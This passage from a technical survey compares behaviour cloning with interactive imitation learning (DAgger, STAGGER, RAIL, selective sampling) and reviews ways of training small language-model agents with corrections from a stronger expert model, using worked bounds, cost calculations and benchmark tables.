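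If the ditch has no exit, the learner can reduce its loss only by making fewer wrong turns. To lose one step on average, it would have to cut its wrong turns from one in 100 steps to about one in 5,000. More generally, *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves that in unrecoverable tasks, even a learner with feedback on its own states needs an error rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/T to keep its loss linear in T.

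In intermediate cases, where recovery takes k steps, *Feedback in Imitation Learning* shows that DAgger's loss grows with kT, while a behavior-cloned policy's loss can still grow with T². If a ditch takes five steps to leave, the learner that has been taught the way out loses about 4.6.

### When cloning does as well as asking

These worst cases allow a separate rule for every step, so a 100-step task contains 100 policies to learn. Practical learners nearly always use one policy throughout. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this changes the comparison. They assume that

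- the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies
- the expert's policy belongs to that set
- the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R.

The clone chooses the policy with the lowest log loss, the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all the demonstrated actions. This is the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely. If the expert is deterministic, the clone's shortfall after N demonstrations is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

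8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N

The bound depends on the length of the task, T, only through R. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the bound is linear in T, whereas the older analysis gave a bound quadratic in T.

The argument is easiest to follow if all the candidate policies are deterministic too, in which case the constant drops from 8 to 1.

1. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the expert at least once on a share p of the expert's trips. It fits all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN).
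2. Allowing for |Π| candidates, any policy that fits all the demonstrations has p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N, with probability 1 − δ.
3. The clone and the expert go through the same states until their first disagreement. The clone therefore disagrees somewhere on the same share p of its own trips.
4. A trip with a disagreement loses at most R, so the shortfall is at most Rp.

With 500 candidate policies and 100 demonstrations, we can be 95% confident that the learned policy disagrees with the expert in at most 9.2% of trips, whether a trip has 100 steps or 10,000. Covariate shift stops mattering at the third step of the proof, because the proof counts everything after the first disagreement as an error. Log loss extends the result to policies that output probabilities.

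The quadratic formula is still correct for a fixed error rate per step. But if the expert uses the same policy at every step, a longer demonstration contains more examples of that policy, which lowers the error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues had made this point for experts who follow a linear rule. The advantage disappears if each step has a separate policy. For 100 states and four actions, log|Π| is 139 if all steps share a policy and about 13,900 if each of 100 steps has its own, so the factor of T returns.

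Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than order T/N on every task of this kind, even if it can query the expert in every state it visits. Their proof uses only two states, two actions, two candidate policies and u = 1. So under these conditions, interaction has no worst-case advantage per episode.

The guarantee for ordinary cloning depends on whether the set of available policies contains the expert's. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) calls the setting realizable if the learner knows that it does, and agnostic otherwise. If the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a share ε of steps, the guarantee gains a term of order RTε, which is quadratic in T again when R = T. The kart-racing learner that kept falling off its track was a linear controller copying a person, so it was probably in the agnostic setting, and its failures are compatible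 with the new theorem.

The result is also weaker when the expert's actions are partly random. The learner's shortfall can then shrink as slowly as 1/√N, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows with T² whether or not the learner can query the expert.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the clone the same network architecture as the expert, so a perfect copy was possible. They scaled the reward so that longer episodes weren't worth more. With longer episodes, the clone did no worse in a simulated walking task and slightly better in an Atari game. In a task that required closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, it fell further short of the expert as the sequences got longer. The researchers attribute this to the expert needing a more complex policy for longer sequences. These tests support the theorem when its assumptions hold, but they can't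 show how often a learner can represent a human expert's policy.

Querying the expert can still greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed on particular tasks. In one example, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step. DAgger learns the correction from a few episodes, while behavior cloning has to learn the first move. Another example adds a state that the expert never visits, where its label would reveal which candidate policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a handful of episodes, but DAgger never goes there and learns no faster than behavior cloning. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, but the second still supports choosing states by expected information, as active IRL methods do.

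### What counting trips hides

Suppose one drive in 100 takes place entirely in fog. Two candidate policies agree in clear weather but differ in fog, where each wrong action adds 1 to the loss. After 100 drives, there is a 37% chance that the learner has never encountered fog, whether it or the expert was driving. It then has to guess which policy is right, even if it was allowed to ask the expert questions during those drives.

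The four learners below all have the same chance of meeting fog, and all can identify the right policy if they do.

| How the learner gets labels | Drives | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| The expert demonstrates | 100 | 10,000 |
| DAgger, with every state labelled | 100 | 10,000 |
| One random state per drive | 100 | 100 |
| Only where the two policies differ | 100 | 1 at most |

An analysis that counts trips rates all four as equally expensive. It gives a learner no credit for leaving most of its states unlabelled.

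### One label per run

Li and Zhang therefore count labelled states. Their variant of DAgger, called STAGGER, asks about one random state in each run and then updates the policy on the log loss. When it has finished, the learner has a collection of policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode. Under the same assumptions as before, with a deterministic expert and mistakes that cost at most u, its shortfall after m labels is at most

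uT [log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)] / m

To compare STAGGER with cloning, suppose one answer takes as much expert effort as C steps of an ordinary demonstration. Then m answers take as much effort as Cm/T demonstrations, and with that many demonstrations the bound for cloning is of order RT log|Π|/(Cm). STAGGER has the better bound if C is well below R/u.

With 500 candidate policies and a 100-step task with a total reward of up to 100, the clone needs about 92,100 demonstrated actions by the four-step argument to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1 with 95% confidence.

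| Most that one mistake can cost (u) | Labels STAGGER needs | Price per answer at which cloning becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,221 | 75 |
| 20 | 24,400 | 3.8 |
| 99 | 120,800 | 0.8 |

In the last row, cloning is cheaper even if an answer costs no more than a demonstrated step.

STAGGER saves labels within each episode, which is consistent with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues. It needs an episode for every label, so it still runs about as many episodes as their theorem requires. Li and Zhang add that labelling whole trajectories can take T times as many labels, because the learner can't update its policy until the full batch arrives.

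The experiments used four simulated robots, with 1,000-step episodes and neural networks as experts. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of the robots. The gains were clearest on the harder tasks and small on the easier ones. Halving the labels is useful, but it is far below the factor of 75 in the example. The theory also covers only discrete actions, while these robots have continuous ones.

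A learner that starts without demonstrations wastes many of its early questions, because its first policies rarely reach the states that matter. Li and Zhang's hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, discards every policy that contradicts a set of demonstrations, then asks the expert questions to choose among the rest. Its guarantee is roughly as good as the better of the guarantees for demonstrations alone and questions alone.

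They also built a task in which the hybrid does far better than either method. A walker follows a cliff edge, where any wrong step is fatal. The walker occasionally slips onto a safe slope, where a wrong step leads to a rest area. The walker can leave the rest area only by an action that the expert never demonstrates.

- The clone learns the cliff edge but gets stuck in the rest area.
- STAGGER keeps falling off the cliff before it has learned the edge.
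- WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a question.

In a simulation with 200 states on the edge and 1,000 on the slope, 800 demonstrated actions were enough to give the hybrid a clear lead for the same total cost. With only 200 demonstrated actions, it still had to learn much of the edge by falling. On the four robots, it did about as well as STAGGER when answers and demonstrated steps cost the same. When answers cost twice as much, the hybrid beat both other methods if it had a suitable number of demonstrations.

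### Borrowing from ordinary active learning

Picking states at random still wastes labels on states where the learner can already predict the expert's action. Active learning for ordinary classification avoids much of this. Suppose a learner must find the angle at which the expert switches from pushing a pole left to pushing it right. With random examples, it needs on the order of 1/ε labels to reach an error rate of ε. If it always requests a label at the midpoint of the range where that angle could still lie, it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 labels instead of about 1,000.

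Judah, Fern and Dietterich, in *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*, showed how to use such a method for imitation. (A journal version followed in 2014.) An active classifier needs a supply of unlabelled examples to choose from, in this case states like those the expert visits. But generating these states would take the expert's own actions, which count as labels. Their algorithm, RAIL (Reduction-based Active Imitation Learning), generates them by running the learner's policy in a simulator:

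1. Start with any policy.
2. Run it in the simulator to produce unlabelled states.
3. Let the active classifier choose which of these states to ask about, and train a new policy with a low error rate on the whole supply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T rounds.

Each round extends the agreement with the expert by about one step. After t rounds, the policy mostly agrees with the expert for the first t steps, so after T rounds it mostly agrees throughout. If every round achieves an error rate of ε, the final shortfall is at most εT³. For a shortfall of at most Δ, the label counts are therefore of order

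T log(T³/Δ) for RAIL, and T³/Δ for passive learning

For 100 steps and Δ = 1, leaving out constants, active learning needs about 1,400 labels and passive learning needs about a million. The paper also prints a logarithm in the passive count, which contradicts its own formula for passive classification. A later analysis by Foster and colleagues reduces the passive count to order T² log|Π|/Δ when all the steps share a policy.

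RAIL's count is close to STAGGER's 1,221, but it grows much more slowly as Δ shrinks. For Δ = 0.01, RAIL needs about 1,800 labels and STAGGER needs 122,100. RAIL also doesn't require mistakes to be recoverable. However, its logarithmic growth holds only for policy classes that active learning can search this efficiently, and the expert's policy must belong to the class.

RAIL-DW, the version that Judah and colleagues tested, queries the expert about one state at a time and has no such proof. It trains five policies on random resamples of its data and runs each of them. For every state reached, it multiplies how much the five policies disagree there by how common such states are, then queries the expert about the state with the highest product.

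In a cart-pole balancing task, RAIL-DW performed perfectly after 30 to 35 queries, while a passive learner that received labels step by step along the expert's path needed about 100 to get close. RAIL-DW mostly queried states near the angle where the expert changes direction. A learner using Chernova and Veloso's confidence rule also improved quickly, but its confidence rose too early and it stopped querying before its policy was good. In a battle game, the passive learner improved for about 10 labels and then stalled, because the rest of the expert's path contained little new information.

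The experts in the pole and battle tasks were programs. A threefold saving in labels is also much smaller than the formulas suggest. Versions of RAIL that ignored how often a state occurs did worse, which is good evidence that a learner should consider both that frequency and its own uncertainty.

### Deciding with a noisy expert

RAIL collects a supply of states before it chooses among them. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, prove bounds for a learner that must decide on the spot whether to ask about the current state. Their expert is noisy, and its margin in a state is the probability of its likeliest answer minus that of the runner-up. The learner keeps a model of these probabilities and asks if

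margin(s) ≤ 2γΔ(s)

Here margin(s) is the margin according to the learner's model, and Δ(s) is the largest difference in state s between that model and any other that fits the answers so far. The constant γ depends on how the model turns scores into probabilities, and is 1 if the scores are the probabilities. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2, so the margin is 0.6. If the other plausible models differ from it by at most 0.1, none of them would reverse the choice, and the learner acts. If they differ by up to 0.35, one of them could reverse the choice, so the learner asks the expert.

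Over n states, the number of labels is at most of order

n_ε + Reg · E / ε²

for whichever ε gives the lowest total, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term, n_ε, counts the states where the expert's own margin is at most ε. Reg measures how quickly the regression method learns, and for a linear model with d parameters it is about d log n. E, the eluder dimension, roughly measures how many times a new state can surprise a learner that has fitted all the earlier answers.

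With d = 10, E = 10 and margins always above 0.5, this bound gives about 5,500 labels for a million states, ignoring constants. Plain DAgger would request a million. But if the expert is nearly undecided in 2% of the states, the bound rises by 20,000 labels. These near-ties then account for most of the labels in the bound, as they probably do in reward inference.

Sekhari and colleagues extend the rule to imitation with an algorithm called RAVIOLI. Only near-ties on the path the expert would follow without noise then count, even if the learner strays into more ambiguous states. On a pole-balancing task, RAVIOLI matched learners that query the expert at every state, while making significantly fewer queries.

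Sekhari and colleagues also prove that with a noisy expert, learning from demonstrations alone can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with T. Order T² demonstrations are enough for Foster and colleagues because their clone only has to match the noisy expert's performance, whereas Sekhari's learner has to match what the expert would achieve without the noise. If the expert slips on 10% of steps and any slip leads off the correct path, only one 100-step demonstration in about 38,000 shows the whole path. A learner that can ask the expert follows the path itself, asking repeatedly in each state to average out the noise.

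### Which cost favours which method

If a project measures expert effort by the number of demonstrations, it has little reason to query the expert when the expert is consistent and the learner can represent a policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour. In that case, behaviour cloning achieves the best possible worst-case rate without running a partly trained policy. If the learner can't represent such a policy, or if the demonstrations never show important recoveries, it may need to query the expert regardless of how the project measures effort.

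When the expert's work is measured by the number of labels, asking at single states is more efficient, provided that mistakes are recoverable or the learner can search its policies efficiently. This measure suits a planning program that computes each action separately, because C is then about 1. With a person, C can be much higher and the answer may be wrong. Of these formulas, only Sekhari's allows for wrong answers. Li and Zhang note that a short corrective takeover may take less effort than separate answers for each of its states, but they leave that calculation to later work.

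These label counts ignore the number of runs, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a real robot, 1,221 labels from STAGGER would mean 1,221 episodes, many of them with a poor policy, and cloning or a hybrid could easily take less work overall. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) addresses this problem with RECON, a method for choosing where a learner should gather experience of its environment. RECON favours states from which the current policy can get back to the expert's path. When the learner instead explored where its model was most uncertain, its early progress was not much affected, but it performed worse later, most clearly in a walking task and a maze. RECON saves runs rather than labels, but this result suggests that recoverability is also useful for deciding where to explore.

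## Training language-model agents with expert corrections

The theory of expert labels mostly assumes an expert who can answer correctly in any state at any time. A strong language model comes closer to this than a person does, so researchers have begun using strong models as experts to train smaller ones.

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes some reasoning and calls a tool, for example to run a command or open a file, and the environment returns the output. The state is the whole interaction so far:

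s_t = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

where x is the task description, each a is one of the agent's turns and each o is the environment's response. An action is a whole turn, often hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. The learner gives each token a probability based on everything before it, and supervised training raises the sum of the log-probabilities of the expert's tokens.

Covariate shift is a broader problem for language-model agents than for robots. When an agent edits the wrong file, it changes the project, and its mistaken reasoning also stays in the history and influences every later turn.

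### Whose states and whose actions

The main training methods differ in whose behaviour produces the states and whose actions the learner trains on. The table follows a comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Method | States | Actions | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning (fine-tuning on expert trajectories) | Expert's | Expert's | Copies every token |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner's | Learner's | Makes the actions of better runs more likely |
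| On-policy distillation | Learner's | Learner's | Makes tokens more likely if the expert model rates them higher than the learner does |
| DAgger-style training | Learner's, or a mixture | Expert's | Copies every token |

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert, but the reward usually comes only at the end of a run and doesn't show which turn was at fault. GRPO, a common algorithm, runs the learner several times on the same task and compares each run's reward with the group's average. If the learner succeeds on 5% of its attempts, all the runs in a group of eight fail 66% of the time, and the group then gives no training signal.

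On-policy distillation provides a signal for every token. The learner does the task by itself, and the expert model then scores each token the learner wrote by

log π_E(token) − log π(token)

If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert model gives it 0.05, the score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the expert model gives it 0.9, the score is +0.59. Computing the score requires the expert model's token probabilities, which closed models may not provide. The method also scores only what the learner tried. If the learner never runs the tests, distillation can penalise what it does instead but doesn't show it the command for running them.

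A weak learner also makes mistakes early, so the expert model scores tokens in runs that are already hopeless. *SOD* (2026) presents a version for small agents that weights each turn separately. In one example, the weight falls from 1.00 to 0.41 as three turns in a row fail with indentation errors, then rises to 1.20 after the learner rewrites the code.

DAgger-style training needs only the text of the expert's answers, so it works with closed models and, in principle, with people.

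### Letting the expert finish the run

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues proposed a simple version for software repair in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They collect each training example as follows.

1. Draw a switch turn at random, between 0 and 30.
2. Let the learner work on the bug until then.
3. Let the expert model take over and finish. It receives the history in its usual format, with no hint that another model wrote the beginning.
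4. Test the repair, and discard the run if any test fails.
5. Train the learner on the expert's turns only. The learner's own turns stay in the history as context but are masked, which means that the learner isn't trained to repeat them.

A completed run can be checked by its outcome, unlike a single DAgger label. However, the method lacks DAgger's no-regret guarantee because the states after the switch depend more and more on the expert.

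The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, so the scores here are useful only for comparing methods within a study.

Lauffer and colleagues trained learners with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The smaller learner solved 14% more issues when trained with expert corrections than with cloning, and the larger solved 13% more, a gain of 23 issues out of 500. The larger learner's training data was an even mixture of corrections and full expert runs, which worked better than either kind alone.

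Lauffer and colleagues compared their best model with a published model cloned from about 5,000 expert runs. The published model's reported score was 40.2%, but it scored 36.4% when they ran it themselves. Their own model scored 40.0%, 3.6 points above the re-run and 0.2 points below the published score. Changing the test setup made as much difference as the new training method, so only the comparisons they ran themselves are good evidence for the method.

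Some runs passed the tests but were not worth copying, because the agent solved an easy problem despite reading the same files over and over. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run that repeated an identical action three times in a row or called file-reading commands 20 or more times in a row. The table shows the share of issues solved with and without this filter and the masking.

| | 7B learner (SWE-bench Lite) | 32B learner (SWE-bench Verified) |
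|---|---|---|
| Before training on corrections | 13.3% | 31.2% |
| Full method | 17% | 40% |
| Without the repetition filter | 11% | 36.4% |
| Without masking | 17% | 31.8% |

The filter removed only 8.5% of the smaller learner's runs, but without it, training made that learner worse. Masking made no difference to the smaller learner but accounted for nearly all of the larger one's gain.

The time of the switch mattered less. With equal amounts of data, switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%. The highest and lowest scores differ by eight issues, too few to show that later switches are better.

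### A label at every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to the original DAgger. They mix the learner's actions with an expert model's turn by turn, and reduce the expert's share over the course of training. In a second version, the learner controls the first part of the run and the expert controls the rest. The expert labels every turn in both versions.

The learners had 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The scores cover 466 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified because the others could not run in the test environment.

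| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixture beat distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 and 17 issues. If the results on different issues are independent, each difference has a standard error of at most about 3 points, so neither is conclusive alone. But both learners show the same ordering, so together the results are moderate evidence for the mixture. The table is not a fair test of reinforcement learning, which used only 293 training tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available.

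The mixture was already ahead of distillation after about 3,000 training samples, when the 4B learner solved 20% of a 100-issue subset with the mixture and 13% with distillation. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that the expert's turns keep early runs from becoming hopeless. With more data, the mixture reached 26%, while cloning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

The mixture also improved the repairs themselves. The untrained 4B learner submitted repairs for 52% of the issues, and 21% of those repairs worked. After cloning, it submitted repairs for 98% of the issues, but only 23% of those repairs worked. Most of the gain from cloning therefore came from submitting repairs for more issues. With the mixture, 28% of the submitted repairs worked.

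Like plain DAgger, this method requests many labels that the learner doesn't need. Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples when they compared how the methods scale, but didn't compare how much work the expert did.

### What the expert has to read

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) makes this missing comparison. It distinguishes the total cost of running the expert model from the amount of expert text the learner trains on. Discarding half of the expert's runs shrinks the training set by about half but does not reduce the cost of running the expert.

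Companies that sell access to language models charge separately for input and output. They charge less for input that the model has just processed, because they keep it in a cache. The expert's total cost is

C = p_in (N_in − N_cache) + p_cache N_cache + p_out N_out

where each N is a number of tokens and each p is a price per token. Cached input typically costs about a tenth as much as fresh input, and output costs four to five times as much.

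Suppose the task description is 1,000 tokens long, and each turn adds 500 tokens from the agent and 500 from the environment. The expert takes over at turn 10, when the history has reached 10,000 tokens. If a fresh input token costs 1 unit, a cached one 0.1 and an output token 5, the expert's turns cost:

- **Turn 10:** 10,000 for reading the whole history and 2,500 for writing the answer, a total of 12,500.
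- **Turn 11:** 1,000 for the 10,000 cached tokens, 1,000 for the new ones and 2,500 for the answer, a total of 4,500.
- **Turn 12:** 1,100 for the 11,000 cached tokens, 1,000 for the new ones and 2,500 for the answer, a total of 4,600.

The three turns together cost 21,600. Continuing to turn 20 would cost 62,000, and about the same amount could instead cover several shorter takeovers in different runs.

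| Length of each takeover | Number of takeovers | Expert turns in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of the run | 1 | 11 | 62,000 |
| Three turns | 3 | 9 | 64,800 |
| One turn | 5 | 5 | 62,500 |

Asking the expert for a single answer at a time covers the most learner states, but most of the money is wasted on the expert's reading. If the expert takes over for many turns, each reading yields more demonstrations, but the later ones come from states that the expert created and the learner may never reach.

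Turn 10 would have cost 4,400 if the expert had done the whole task. A separate answer at that point costs about 2.8 times as much. Li and Zhang call this ratio C, the cost of an answer measured in demonstrated steps. In the earlier 100-step example, the bounds with this value of C would favour asking if a mistake could ruin 20 steps, but cloning if it could ruin almost the whole task.

### How long the expert should continue

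*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* first trains a learner to imitate full expert runs, then compares two ways of collecting more expert data. The first is more full runs. In the second, the learner begins a task and the expert takes over at a random turn, either for a fixed number of turns or to the end.

The researchers used three benchmarks. HotpotQA consists of questions that require several Wikipedia searches, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and OpenThoughts-TB-Dev has 70 command-line tasks. The table compares expert continuations with the best result from cloning alone.

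| Benchmark | Expert's turns per takeover | Gain over the best clone, in points (95% interval) | Saving in expert cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Up to 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev | Up to 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | To the end | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 5% |

On ALFWorld, takeovers of up to five turns used 22% fewer expert tokens than full continuations. Their success rate was 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

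The 83% saving partly reflects how little extra demonstrations helped on the command-line tasks. The clone scored 11.4% with 1,520 expert runs and 13.6% with about 11,400, its best result. Combining half of the 1,520 runs with 760 takeovers of up to three turns each raised the score to 19.1%. The saving would be smaller on tasks where cloning still improves with more data.

On the same tasks, the learner did much worse when the expert took only one turn per takeover. It scored 11.3%, no better than before. Using three turns cost only 11% more in total. One turn may be too short to show how to recover from a mistake. On HotpotQA, where a run has at most five turns, going from one turn to three added only half a point.

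These results support short takeovers, but the best length depends on the task, and the researchers have no rule for choosing it in advance. They also collected corrections only once, from a fixed learner, so the best length might be different in a second round.

Short takeovers also did well against methods that train on the learner's own actions. On HotpotQA, two versions of reinforcement learning needed 4.5 and 5.6 times as much computing time to pass the accuracy of single-turn takeovers. On ALFWorld, three-turn takeovers reached 77.2% in unseen households, compared with at most 72.9% for distillation, which used about 15 times as much processor time. Much of that extra time was spent waiting for new runs, and distillation needed only about twice as many calculations. Each method was trained only once, so the size of these advantages is uncertain.

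### Asking only after a failed run

A learner can save expert time by requesting corrections only for its failed runs. The study tested this on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, where a program can check whether a run succeeded. The expert took over each failed run at a random turn and continued to the end, and the learner trained only on the continuations that succeeded.

Filtering the runs reduced the expert's cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% on ALFWorld compared with continuing every run, and roughly halved the training data. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively, but only the HotpotQA drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. When the learner trained on only the first three turns of each continuation on HotpotQA and the first five on ALFWorld, accuracy returned to within 0.14 points of the unfiltered method.

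Cutting the continuations this way removed only about 2% of the training text. The researchers suspect that the longest continuations show the expert struggling before it succeeds, which makes their late turns poor examples.

Discarding the expert's own failures did not clearly help. With this filter alone, accuracy was 0.25 points lower on HotpotQA and 1.2 points higher on ALFWorld, and both differences could be due to chance. The filter reduced the training text by 33% on HotpotQA and 11% on ALFWorld, but the expert's cost stayed the same.

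Even a random choice of turn can favour some tasks over others. Lauffer and colleagues draw the switch turn from a fixed range and discard the draw if the learner has finished by then, so longer runs are more likely to yield a correction. Suppose half the tasks take the learner 2 turns and half take 100. If the range covers all 100 turns, about 98% of the corrections come from the long tasks. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* instead draws from the turns each run contains, which splits the corrections evenly between short and long tasks. The even split seems the safer default, since a run may be long only because the learner got stuck.

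### Letting a model find the mistake

Knowing that a run failed doesn't reveal where it went wrong. Suppose a 20-turn run fails because of a mistake at turn 8, and the expert takes over at a random turn. The chance of covering the mistake is 5% for a one-turn takeover, 15% for a three-turn takeover, and 40% for one that lasts to the end of the run. If a takeover that lasts to the end starts after the mistake, the expert can still demonstrate a recovery, if one is possible.

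Alternatively, the expert model can read the failed run and choose which turn to correct. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, do this with an expert that has information hidden from the learner, such as where the objects are in ALFWorld or which product is correct in a shopping task. They argue that recovering from someone else's mistake is often harder than doing the task, and that the extra information makes the expert's corrections more reliable. Their method, LEAP, trains the learner on the corrected turns and repeats the process for several rounds.

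| Task | Learner after cloning | Learner after LEAP | Expert model without the hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 29.4% | 61.8% | 58.4% |
| InterCode (shell commands) | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The 8-billion-parameter learner on ALFWorld thus outperformed GPT-4o, the much stronger model that had corrected it. GPT-4o's score is a low standard for comparison, because it had the objects' locations when it gave corrections but not when it was tested.

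The hidden information can also make a correction impossible to learn from. If the expert knows that the mug is in drawer 3, it can answer "open drawer 3", but the learner has nothing in its history from which to infer that location. An answer such as "check the shelves and cabinets first" teaches a search that works in other houses. Choudhury and Sodhi tested experts that used the hidden information to different degrees. The success rate on ALFWorld was 73% when the expert used very little of it, 91% when it used a moderate amount, and 5% when it used it too freely. The expert's answers must therefore be correct and depend only on what the learner can see.

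*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SCoRe, a method that uses as little expert text as possible.

1. The learner attempts the task alone.
2. If its answer is wrong, the expert model finds the earliest mistake and rewrites that one turn.
3. The learner continues from the corrected turn. If it fails again, the expert corrects the next mistake, up to five times.
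4. If the learner eventually succeeds, the corrected run becomes training data.
5. A final stage uses reinforcement learning, starting each run just before the original mistake. The learner earns a partial reward for reproducing the expert's correction and a smaller one for at least avoiding its old mistake.

Most tasks that needed help needed only one correction. Expert help used an average of 811 tokens for mathematics and 1,260 for search questions, including the tokens the expert read. The table gives average scores over eight sets of mathematics and factual questions, for a learner with 7 billion parameters and an expert with 72 billion.

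| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning full expert runs | 43.0 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 48.2 |
| SCoRe, corrected runs only | 46.1 |
| SCoRe with its reinforcement-learning stage | 52.3 |
| Expert model | 51.1 |

Two thirds of SCoRe's gain over cloning came from the reinforcement-learning stage. The expert's help still mattered in that stage because the expert had identified the turn from which the learner started practising. When the learner practised from the beginning of each task instead, its score fell to 48.4.

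SCoRe also trains on runs that the learner mostly generated itself, the kind of data that Lauffer and colleagues found harmful to their larger learner. One possible reason for the difference is that SCoRe's expert reads each failed run and replaces the turns it judges wrong, while in the software experiments a failed search could stay in the history.

Lyu and colleagues also claim that SCoRe's errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task, whereas cloning's errors can grow with the square of the length. This follows almost directly from their definitions. They count each wrong action as one error and assume that the learner errs on at most a share ε of the states it reaches itself. Over H turns, any such policy makes at most Hε errors on average, however it was trained. The proof does not show that correcting the earliest mistake makes ε small, which is the difficult part. Lyu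 and colleagues describe the result as conditional, and their experiments are better evidence for SCoRe.

The latest method of this kind is PivotOPD, from September 2026. According to *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, PivotOPD's expert model finds the pivotal mistakes in a run and takes over briefly at each one, providing a corrected action and a few turns of recovery.

### States chosen without measuring information

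Most of these methods choose states at random or because the learner failed there. Li and colleagues query the expert at every state, while LEAP and SCoRe use a model to judge where the mistake is. None of them estimates how much the learner would gain from an answer, as the acquisition functions in active IRL are designed to do.

A failed run is a rough sign that an answer could be valuable, since the learner certainly lost something. But failure alone doesn't distinguish rare mistakes from frequent ones or show whether the learner would understand the correction. Looking only for failures also misses runs that succeeded by luck.

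The obvious substitute, the learner's uncertainty about its next turn, could easily mislead. An agent may be equally likely to list a directory with either of two equivalent commands. The entropy is then high even though the choice makes no difference, as in the jail of the mud world. A useful score would have to compare the effects of the possible turns, not their wording. Running several candidate turns from a saved state would be one way to do this, but each question would then require more computation.

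The corrections in all these experiments came from models, but Lauffer and colleagues suggest extending their method to human experts. An expert reading 250 words a minute would need about half an hour to read a history of 10,000 tokens, which is roughly 7,500 words of English. The expert could then probably judge the next few turns quickly, so short takeovers may suit people even better than single answers. However, people may also label badly when faced with a half-finished job that someone else has done wrong, and experiments with expert models can't show how often that would happen.
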